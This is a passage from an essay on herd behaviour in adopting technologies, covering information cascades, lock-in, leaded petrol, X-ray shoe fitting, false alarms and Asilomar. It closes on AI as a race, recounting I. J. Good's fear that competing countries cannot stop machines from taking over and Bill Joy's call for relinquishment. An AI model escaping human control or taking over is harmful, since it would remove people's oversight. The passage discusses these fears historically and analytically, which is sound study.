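| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Cascades also start quickly. Even when the signals are barely better than guesses, the chance that ten people choose without starting one is less than 0.1%. The order in which people choose can matter more than what they know. If the first two people have favourable signals and the next two have unfavourable ones, everyone may adopt, but if the same four people choose in the opposite order, everyone may reject.

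The basic model assumes that nobody sees how earlier adopters fared. This is unrealistic for restaurants, since a few bad dinners soon become known. It is much more realistic for a product whose harm appears late, because until then people can see how many others have adopted it but not how many it will harm. Their private signals about such a distant harm are also likely to be poor, and the top row of the table shows that the crowd's choice is then little better than a guess.

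### Why a small piece of evidence can turn the crowd

The millions of people who join a cascade add nothing to what the first few knew, even though their numbers make it look stronger. With p at 0.7, someone who sees the crowd but has not yet looked at their own signal should be about 75% confident that the crowd is right, whether it contains two people or two million.

If a public body then tests the device, exactly as accurately as one person's signal, and gets an unfavourable result, confidence that the device is good falls from 75% to about 57%. The next person with a favourable signal will still adopt it, but one with an unfavourable signal will now put the chance that it is good at 36% and refuse. The report has made people use their own information again, so others can once more learn from their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that even a public signal slightly weaker than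 one person's private signal can have this effect.

They also calculated the effect of repeated public reports. With signals that are 75% accurate and no public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public report per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

But a weak report can do harm if it comes out before anyone has chosen, because people may follow it instead of their own signals, and then nobody learns what those signals were. The paper's example is oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol, lost popularity when a new study contradicted them, and later turned out to be moderately effective. An expert who goes first can do similar harm, because everyone else defers to one opinion. According to the later survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the Sanhedrin,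 the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this by voting in reverse order of seniority.

Examples from actual technologies do not fit the theory neatly. Farmers in Iowa took an average of nine years to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing about it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a cascade of rejection held them back until better information arrived. But the farmers may also have been waiting for the price to fall or for a variety that suited their soil. In a New Mexico village with 84 growers, the share planting a new hybrid rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. They may have copied one another in adopting the hybrid, but they corrected the mistake through direct experience, which cannot help with a harm nobody has yet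 felt.

### People copy less than they should

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) turned the model into a laboratory game. The experimenter secretly picked one of two urns. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. Six students took turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it was. Each earned two dollars for a right answer. The ball was the private signal, and it pointed to the correct urn two times out of three. In the main version of the game, the early guesses gave a later player good reason to ignore her own ball in 56 rounds. A cascade formed in 41 of those rounds, sometimes on the wrong urn.

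*Information Cascades*, an account of a later experiment, reports replicating the result. But a cascade in the laboratory does not prove that the players worked out the probabilities. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the players' choices much better than correct reasoning did.

This turned out to be a general pattern. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments and worked out which guess had paid best in each situation. When it paid to follow the others against their own signal, most players stuck with their own signal. On average they abandoned it only when the odds against it were worse than two to one, although anything worse than even odds should have been enough.

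Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, thought this was too harsh. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told the players the true figure. The estimates could be badly off in small samples. For four of the experimental set-ups, they implied that the first player, who had nobody to copy, might do better by going against her own ball. Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors used the true figures instead, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that people made the right choice 60% of the time when they should have copied, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and 92% of the time when they should have trusted themselves. Even where copying was best, people still earned 87% of what perfect choices would have brought them. People look less stubborn with the true figures, but in both analyses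 they lean towards their own information.

This result fits poorly with the idea of a mindless herd. In the worked example, when Carol's own signal is unfavourable, the odds in favour of copying are only about 1.3 to 1, and an average player would need better odds before giving up her own view. Sticking to that view makes her slightly less likely to be right, but it helps the people after her, who can see what she really thought. If Bob always followed his own signal instead of tossing a coin, his choice would be better evidence, and the cascades that did form would more often be right.

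The players in these games knew exactly how reliable everyone's signal was, and nobody was promoting either urn to them. Buyers of technology rarely have these advantages. Market experience doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In experiments described in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, some professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed the mistaken choices of others against their own signals.

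### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

In 2006 the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, an experiment on something closer to a real market. They set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Each world's count started from zero, so the experiment in effect ran the same history eight times.

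In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among the visitors who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. The best songs, judged by the independent visitors' downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment the researchers ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and both effects became stronger. Some of that increase may have come from people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of a list, rather than from respect for one another's taste.

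Salganik and colleagues pointed out that social influence also makes success look predictable in hindsight. The more visitors know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, and the winner looks like the obvious favourite. Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds would have had no reason to suspect that a different song could have won. The same is true of a technology that dominates its market. Its popularity suggests that it was probably not the worst option, but is much weaker evidence that it was the best.

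Downloading a bad song wastes only a few minutes, so people had little reason to be careful, and taste differs from person to person in a way that danger does not. Software is a closer comparison. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a 2009 study by Duan, Gu and Whinston of free programs on the website CNET, where downloads fell steeply with each step down the popularity ranking. The three researchers tested several explanations and favoured cascades.

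### Arthur: when each new user makes leaving harder

Besides providing information, a crowd can change how useful a technology is. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of lock-in, in which each new user makes a technology more useful to the next. A telephone network is the simplest case, but a popular machine also becomes more useful as it attracts more repairers, trained operators and spare parts.

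Suppose two systems, A and B, compete for customers who arrive in random order. Half of the customers prefer A, which is worth 10 to them, while B is worth 6. The other half have the opposite tastes. Every existing user adds 1 to the value of a system. At first each customer buys the system they like. But if enough B-lovers arrive early to put B more than four users ahead, even the people who prefer A will do better with B. After that everyone buys B, and the market is locked in. If a few more A-lovers had arrived early, A would have won instead.

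Arthur was especially interested in how a market might settle on the wrong system. One technology may be better at first, while another would be better still once enough people had used and improved it. If each customer buys whatever is best that day, nobody will use the slower starter long enough to find out. This gives Weizenbaum's argument about the indispensable computer the formal basis it lacked. It also shows that nobody has to be uncritical for this to happen, since every customer in the example checks both systems and buys the one that is better at the time.

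Researchers disagree about how often inferior technologies win in this way. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985 as an early accident that typists could no longer escape. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) re-examined the evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was faster. They found that much of it came from tests its inventor was involved in, and that a 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak. The model shows that a market can get stuck with an inferior product, but each actual case needs separate proof that a better one was available.

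Cascades and lock-in can look identical while they are under way, but they differ in how stable they become. Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed that when people converge because each user benefits the others, the convergence grows more stable over time, whereas a cascade with a million followers is as fragile as one with three. A bad safety report might end the cascade within weeks, while customers in a locked-in market could believe the same report and carry on as before. A technology can also begin as a cascade and end in lock-in, if people adopt it because others seem to know something and then arrange their work around it. In that case, the report has to come early, before people depend on the technology, to have much effect.

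### Failing in good company

People sometimes copy others to protect their reputations, even when they learn nothing from them and gain nothing from using the same product. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that worldly wisdom teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than ...". In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled managers who follow this advice.

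Suppose two fund managers decide in turn whether to invest in the same new company. Some managers are good at their jobs and some are not, but neither they nor their employers know which. Good managers tend to agree because they notice the same real signs of the company's prospects, while poor managers' opinions are unrelated to those prospects. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one manager is bad at the job. If the first manager invests, the second has a reason to invest too, even if she thinks the company will fail. If she refuses and turns out to be wrong, she looks incompetent, but if both invest and lose money, their employers may decide that even good managers could not have foreseen the failure.

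This holds only if the good managers' mistakes are linked. If each of them judged from separate evidence, agreement would be no sign of ability and would not protect them.

The second manager is not uncritical. She may have studied the company for a month and reached the right conclusion before ignoring it, so telling her to think harder would be useless. Her behavior also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four mechanisms behind a rush, because she copies the first manager without believing that he knows better, and most of the money she loses belongs to someone else. A public report that the company was unsound might stop her, because failing would then look foolish even if other managers had failed too. Her employer could also ask for her opinion in writing before she knew what the first manager had done, although she would have to trust the employer not to punish her for an honest mistake.

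### Looking like a proper organisation

Organisations also copy one another to be respectable. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) described three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field alike. Governments and powerful customers demand certain arrangements, members of a profession carry the same ideas from one employer to another, and organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others that seem successful or legitimate. In one of their examples, a public television station reorganised itself into divisions, like a large corporation. Its executives doubted that this was more efficient, and some services were duplicated, but they expected the new structure to impress the companies they dealt with.

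Outsiders struggle to tell whether an organisation has copied a practice for show or because it works. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) tried to distinguish the two by studying when American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where states did not require the rules, the early adopters tended to be cities that had a use for them, such as those with many immigrants, where reformers wanted to break the hold of party bosses. Later, a city's characteristics hardly predicted whether it would adopt the rules. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then a proper city was expected to have them. However, the dates alone cannot rule out that some late adopters had learned from the early ones that the rules worked.

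Eric Abrahamson (1991) thought that researchers too readily assumed that innovations spread because they help the organisations that adopt them. He argued that useless innovations can spread and useful ones can disappear. Organisations may choose freely and well, or a government or another powerful body may force a technique on them. When they are uncertain, they may follow a fashion set by outsiders such as consultants, business schools and the business press, or they may imitate each other in a fad. The distinction between fashions and fads matters because fashion-setters often make a living from promoting new techniques, and can profit from a rush to adopt one whether or not the adopters benefit.

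Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein (2000) studied how such fashions affected the hundred largest industrial companies in the United States. They counted how often the press linked each company to popular techniques such as quality management and teamwork. The companies with the most mentions did not perform better financially than the others, but people in business admired them more and thought them more innovative and better managed, and their chief executives earned more. Press mentions are an imperfect measure of what a company actually does, but if the finding is right, a chief executive could gain from following a fashion that did not improve the company's financial performance.

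## Dangerous technologies that were adopted, refused or wrongly feared

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, after a scientist had warned the US government about it, and drivers could still buy it somewhere in the world until 2021. A useless management fashion is much easier to abandon, since a company can drop it the year after taking it up. Leaded petrol is one of the clearest cases of a population going over a precipice despite a warning, yet hardly anyone involved seems to have been copying anyone else.

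### Leaded petrol, 1922 to 2021

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) was selling fewer cars than Ford and hoped that a more powerful engine would help it catch up. The engine knocked because the petrol ignited too early. Thomas Midgley, a GM chemist, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel prevented this. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, alcohol would have worked too, but it promised much less profit. In 1924 GM, DuPont and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

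In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets and seriously threaten public health. The Surgeon General, the service's head, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered this. Midgley replied that GM had given the matter "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data. He said the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

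GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. The Ethyl Corporation had the right to approve drafts of the results, and the Bureau's staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their own letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join a GM-funded study and soon afterwards lost his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil.

In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six men had already died at two other plants, including DuPont's at Deepwater, which workers called "the house of butterflies" because of the insects they imagined there. Standard Oil's medical consultant claimed ignorance, but Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* found that the consultant chaired a committee investigating the earlier deaths.

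The day after the fifth man died at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines announced that its experiments showed leaded gasoline posed no danger to the public. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time. New York banned the fuel, and the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales in May 1925, after distributing about 300 million gallons.

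The Surgeon General held a conference on 20 May. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an apparent gift of God, a phrase Rosner and Markowitz used in the title of their history of the dispute, *A 'Gift of God'?*. Henderson told the meeting that between 11 and 15 men had died. He also pointed out that the government could regulate food, but that without an act of Congress the Surgeon General could neither ban a fuel nor spend money investigating it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

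The conference led to a committee of seven experts. Its January 1926 report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that the authorities regulated it. The committee had studied few people for a short time, and it warned that the slight storage of lead it had seen might eventually cause chronic disease. It insisted that the research must continue. For decades, however, nearly all the research came from the industry and from scientists whom the industry paid, and they maintained that the lead in people's bodies was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s independent researchers showed that it was hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution.

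The deaths at Bayway had drawn attention to the wrong danger. The men who died had worked with the concentrated additive, and as the committee said, their deaths revealed little about exhaust fumes. The public suffered the slow poisoning that Clark and Henderson had predicted, and children suffered most. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

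The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency feared that someone would invent a converter that tolerated lead, so it also restricted lead on health grounds. The industry challenged these rules all the way to the Supreme Court and lost. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

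Commercial pressure and suppressed evidence explain how leaded petrol got started. Lock-in helps explain why it lasted, because carmakers designed engines for it and refiners built their business around it. Drivers were not uncritical, since they had no practical way to test a fuel whose name hid the lead. GM could have tested it, but put it on sale without doing so. The committee's report was carefully worded but still did some harm, because sales had stopped and a finding the committee itself considered provisional allowed them to resume.

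### X-rays in the shoe shop

From the mid-1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops in North America and Europe had a shoe-fitting fluoroscope, a machine that showed customers the bones of their feet inside a new pair of shoes. *Baring the Sole* (Duffin and Hayter, 2000) tells the history of the device. According to ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, the customer in effect stood on top of an X-ray tube, usually for 20 seconds, with one millimetre of aluminium in between. Some machines had three settings, with the strongest for men and the weakest for children.

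Doctors knew that X-rays could injure people before shops began using them to fit shoes. Clarence Dally, who had helped Thomas Edison develop an X-ray viewer, died of cancer in 1904 after surgeons had amputated both his arms. In 1946 the American Standards Association recommended that a child have no more than twelve shoe-fitting exposures a year, but a shop assistant could hardly know how many a child had had in other shops. Hempelmann and Williams published separate warnings in a leading medical journal in 1949, and other doctors followed. Pennsylvania banned the machines in 1957. By 1970, according to Lawrence (2008), 33 states had banned them and the rest had imposed strict rules.

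The X-ray machines in shoe shops were not even much use for fitting shoes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation* quotes Duffin and Hayter calling them "nothing more nor less than an elaborate form of advertising". A parent could learn as much by pressing a thumb on the toe of the shoe. A shop owner may also have bought a machine because a competitor had one, which would make this a small race. For the makers and shops, at least, this was certainly closer to uncritical adoption than leaded petrol was, because a physicist with a meter could have measured the dose in an afternoon.

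The machines disappeared quite quickly once states acted, since nothing important depended on them. The size of the harm is unknown. Doctors reported a few serious injuries, mainly to people who worked with the machines, but nobody seems to have followed the children who used them. Adopting the machines may have been foolish but not catastrophic.

### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has published two large collections of such histories. The first (2001) contained 14 cases, including asbestos, benzene, mad cow disease and the collapse of fish stocks. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and newer worries such as mobile phones.

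The editors of the 2013 volume chose its topics with advice from an advisory board, the European Environment Agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. They invited authors who had already studied each case closely. Such people know the evidence best, but some had spent years arguing that the hazard was real. David Gee, who started the project, co-wrote the chapters on leaded petrol and mobile phones. He also wrote the agency's *More or less precaution?*, which argues that much of the opposition to precaution comes from "vested interests".

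The delay between warning and action varied from about a decade to most of a century:

| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury at Minamata | 1956, officials identify the disease | 1968, the factory stops the process responsible | 12 years |
| DBCP, a pesticide that made male workers sterile | 1961 | 1977 | 16 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1970s and 1980s, in the US and then Europe | 50 to 70 years |
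| Lead paint indoors in the US | 1892, a doctor in Australia links paint to sick children | 1971 | 79 years |

These figures depend heavily on the start date chosen, since early warnings are easy to find in hindsight. Lead paint would look less neglected with a start date of 1914, when doctors reported the first case of a child poisoned by it in the United States.

A more serious problem with learning from disasters is that studies of them leave out the warnings that proved wrong. Suppose critics warn about 200 new products, and ten turn out to be disastrous. A book about those ten would contain ten neglected warnings and no mistaken ones, although 19 out of every 20 warnings were wrong. Readers could still learn a lot from it about how companies and governments respond to bad news, but not how likely the next warning is to be right.

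The agency's editors knew about this problem. While preparing the 2001 volume, they asked industry representatives for cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but got none they thought suitable. For the second volume, they commissioned a review.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner carried out the review, which appears in the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They judged only four to be real false alarms, meaning that a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that it did not exist.

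| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Food irradiation |

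Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Of the 88 alleged false alarms they reviewed, 28 were real risks, which shows that people often dismiss real risks as false alarms. Four met a strict definition of a false alarm, but we can infer little from that share about how many warnings are wrong, because the review covered only warnings that someone had already called false.

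The definition leaves out false alarms that the public acted on but the government did not. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues suggested a possible link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but by then many British parents had decided against vaccinating their children. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner did not count the scare. The 11 cases left out for this reason also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, so not all of them were false alarms.

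Some of the other verdicts are doubtful too. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. New evidence can also change a verdict. A review for the World Health Organization by Karipidis and colleagues (2024) found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, which brings that case much closer to a false alarm.

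The lists they drew on were also biased. Many of the 88 cases came from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that has accepted money from industry. The council was collecting mistaken warnings, just as the agency had collected neglected ones, and it picked scares that had attracted wide attention and had already run their course.

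The dangers of food irradiation proved small. Radiation kills insects and bacteria in food without making the food radioactive. US regulators approved irradiated canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew their approval in 1968, a reasonable response to evidence that animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. In 1981 WHO experts reviewed the research and concluded that food was safe to eat after moderate doses of radiation. The United States began to approve more uses in 1983, but many shoppers still did not want irradiated food. Government economists estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice the costs. Hansen and Tickner thought the loss from not using it was modest, because better hygiene can achieve much the same result. They limited their verdict on safety to people who eat the food, because they had not found equally good evidence about the safety of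 workers.

Swine flu was a more harmful false alarm, and the precaution was itself the rushed adoption of a vaccine. In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one of them died. President Ford's advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. One member of an earlier expert committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time the authorities halted the campaign in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. They had heard of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came. If it had, more people would have died while the vaccine was in storage, so the decision to vaccinate everyone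 was easier to criticise afterwards than at the time.

### Asilomar: a pause that held

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Other biologists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

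About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with containment measures that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they were not to attempt the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded.

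As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause, although any of them could have gained by publishing first. People who call for a pause in AI development often cite this. But Berg and his colleagues had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, nobody had a product to sell yet, and the pause lasted only about seven months. The pause also had no effect on secret work. The Soviet Union was then setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

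The dangers that worried Berg turned out to be small or non-existent. The institutes relaxed their strict rules from the late 1970s, laboratories did far more of this research, and no known outbreak followed. This is better evidence of safety than a clean record under the strict rules, which might themselves have prevented an outbreak. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the episode as an overreaction. If he was right, the overreaction did little harm. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982.

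### Temptations that people resisted

Asilomar delayed a technology for a few months. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has argued that people also turn down valuable technologies for decades, which would count against the idea that anything profitable is bound to happen. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of drawbacks that would not directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger wrote case studies of three such technologies, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

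Geoengineering, in this case spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, is a technology that has mostly been refused. Korzekwa put the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have nevertheless prevented most experiments, partly because nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments. This is real restraint, but the temptation may have been weak. A cooler planet would benefit nearly everyone, so no company could easily charge for it, and Korzekwa was not surprised that nobody had deployed geoengineering while the costs of warming were still fairly low. The restraint may also be weakening, since a start-up called Make Sunsets began releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons in 2022.

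Nuclear power is a stronger example of temptation, since power companies can sell electricity. Italy banned it, and Korzekwa attributed a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety regulation. In Hansen and Tickner's account, American power companies had postponed 122 of 191 planned nuclear plants and cancelled another nine by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. They were mostly short of money rather than resisting a temptation. The two accounts overlap, because regulation helped make plants expensive, but they disagree about how much of the retreat was a choice.

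Refusing nuclear power may well have killed people. Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, to close all its reactors within about a decade, and it replaced much of their output by burning more fossil fuel. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The figure is uncertain because it comes from a model of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. The fear of nuclear power had some basis, since reactors have had serious accidents, but coal smoke kills people every year even when the plants run normally.

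In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Nobody ran one for a Covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Korzekwa thought that challenge trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Elsewhere, AI Impacts puts the number of lives at 100,000 to a million. Both estimates depend on manufacturers being able to produce the doses sooner and regulators accepting less evidence from ordinary trials. A likely cause of such caution, according to Korzekwa, is that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for holding back something useful.

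He thought the biggest reason to doubt all three cases was that it was unclear who would have profited. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. The project also brainstormed cases and picked promising ones, so it can show that refusal is possible but not that it is common.

### How often warnings turn out to be right

The best attempt to measure how often warnings about technology prove right used cases that had not been chosen by outcome. The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 health warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies over technology and later checked how they had turned out. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 (58%) were valid and 13 were not.

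Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. One exception was Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) as a journalist and a citizen. Whether a warning was right had no relation to the amount of press coverage or to efforts by journalists or campaigners to hype the story.

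With only 31 cases, even a random sample would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%. This sample was not random, because the list includes only warnings that became public controversies. It omits warnings that everyone ignored and those that a company acted on before the public heard of them. The verdicts are also not final. Hansen and Tickner took one alleged false alarm, mercury in fish, from Mazur's book and judged it to be a real risk.

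So a health warning that became a public controversy in post-war America was about as likely to be right as wrong, and more likely to be right if it came from a working scientist. There is no good reason to assume the same rate for other countries, periods or kinds of technology. Nearly all of these warnings were about particular chemicals, drugs, foods or devices, which a government could ban one at a time. The record cannot show how often warnings of a catastrophe for the whole of humanity are right, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true.

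How to respond to a warning depends on how disruptive the response would be, as well as on how often such warnings prove right. If a warning has about an even chance of being right, suspending a few experiments for seven months is an easy decision, but closing a country's reactors is much harder because people will still need electricity.

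## Artificial intelligence as a race towards disaster, 1998 to 2016

Caution is riskier when a rival might not be cautious too. A country that gives up a decisive weapon alone may lose the next war, a far greater loss than the electricity it would lose by closing its reactors alone. By 1998 I. J. Good had decided that AI was like such a weapon and that nobody would give it up.

### Good changes one word

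Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and in the 1960s he had high hopes for intelligent machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Barrat noted in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition about docility. Gray (2023)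 left it out in *The human era is ending*.

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a short biography. He wrote it playfully, in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After his death his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, a documentary film-maker. In the biography, Good quoted his old opening sentence and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He blamed international competition, which he thought made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and then wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings."

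Good's lemming image does not fit the reason he gave. The lemmings of the myth follow one another without knowing about the cliff, whereas Good's countries would know about the danger and keep going because each feared what another would do if it developed the technology first. By the definitions used here, that is a race. Good wrote only a few sentences on the subject and may have meant only that everyone would go over the cliff together. But anyone who takes the image literally will try to warn countries about a danger they already know about.

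Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already warned that several such machines might come into conflict, and wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. His guess for the date was 1978. International control is the right kind of remedy for a race because it binds every competitor, though the satellite summit is hard to take seriously. By 1998 he seems to have stopped expecting international control.

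Gray went further and argued that humanity cannot steer AI because humanity is not an agent, only many people with conflicting purposes. That is true, but a pause needs only the consent of those who can do the work. Paul Berg and ten colleagues obtained that consent for recombinant DNA with a letter in 1974.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

A similar fear reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Wired, a magazine usually enthusiastic about new technology, published an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread. The technologies also depend more on knowledge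 than on rare materials or large factories, so small groups could use them. Joy wrote that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

Joy blamed both commercial competition and uncritical adoption, a habit of "unquestioning acceptance" of anything new. He also thought that a series of small, sensible steps could add up to a great danger. When he took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis over dinner, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The people in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* who were content to be ruled by machines had made almost the same argument.

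Joy believed that an arms race had not yet begun. He called such a race perhaps the greatest risk of all, because it is very hard to end, but he pointed out that his colleagues, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, faced no enemy. He thought they still had time to choose, and he proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

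Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which treaties on biological and chemical weapons later extended to other countries. It supports his case less than he suggested. By his own account, the United States gave up the weapons because they would be hard to invent and easy for others to copy, so it expected to be safer without them. A country would need a similar self-interested reason to relinquish a technology it expected to profit from. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly built up Biopreparat. Joy did see that inspection would be harder for his three technologies than for nuclear weapons, since companies would be developing them everywhere and would want to protect their secrets. He hoped that scientists would report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm.

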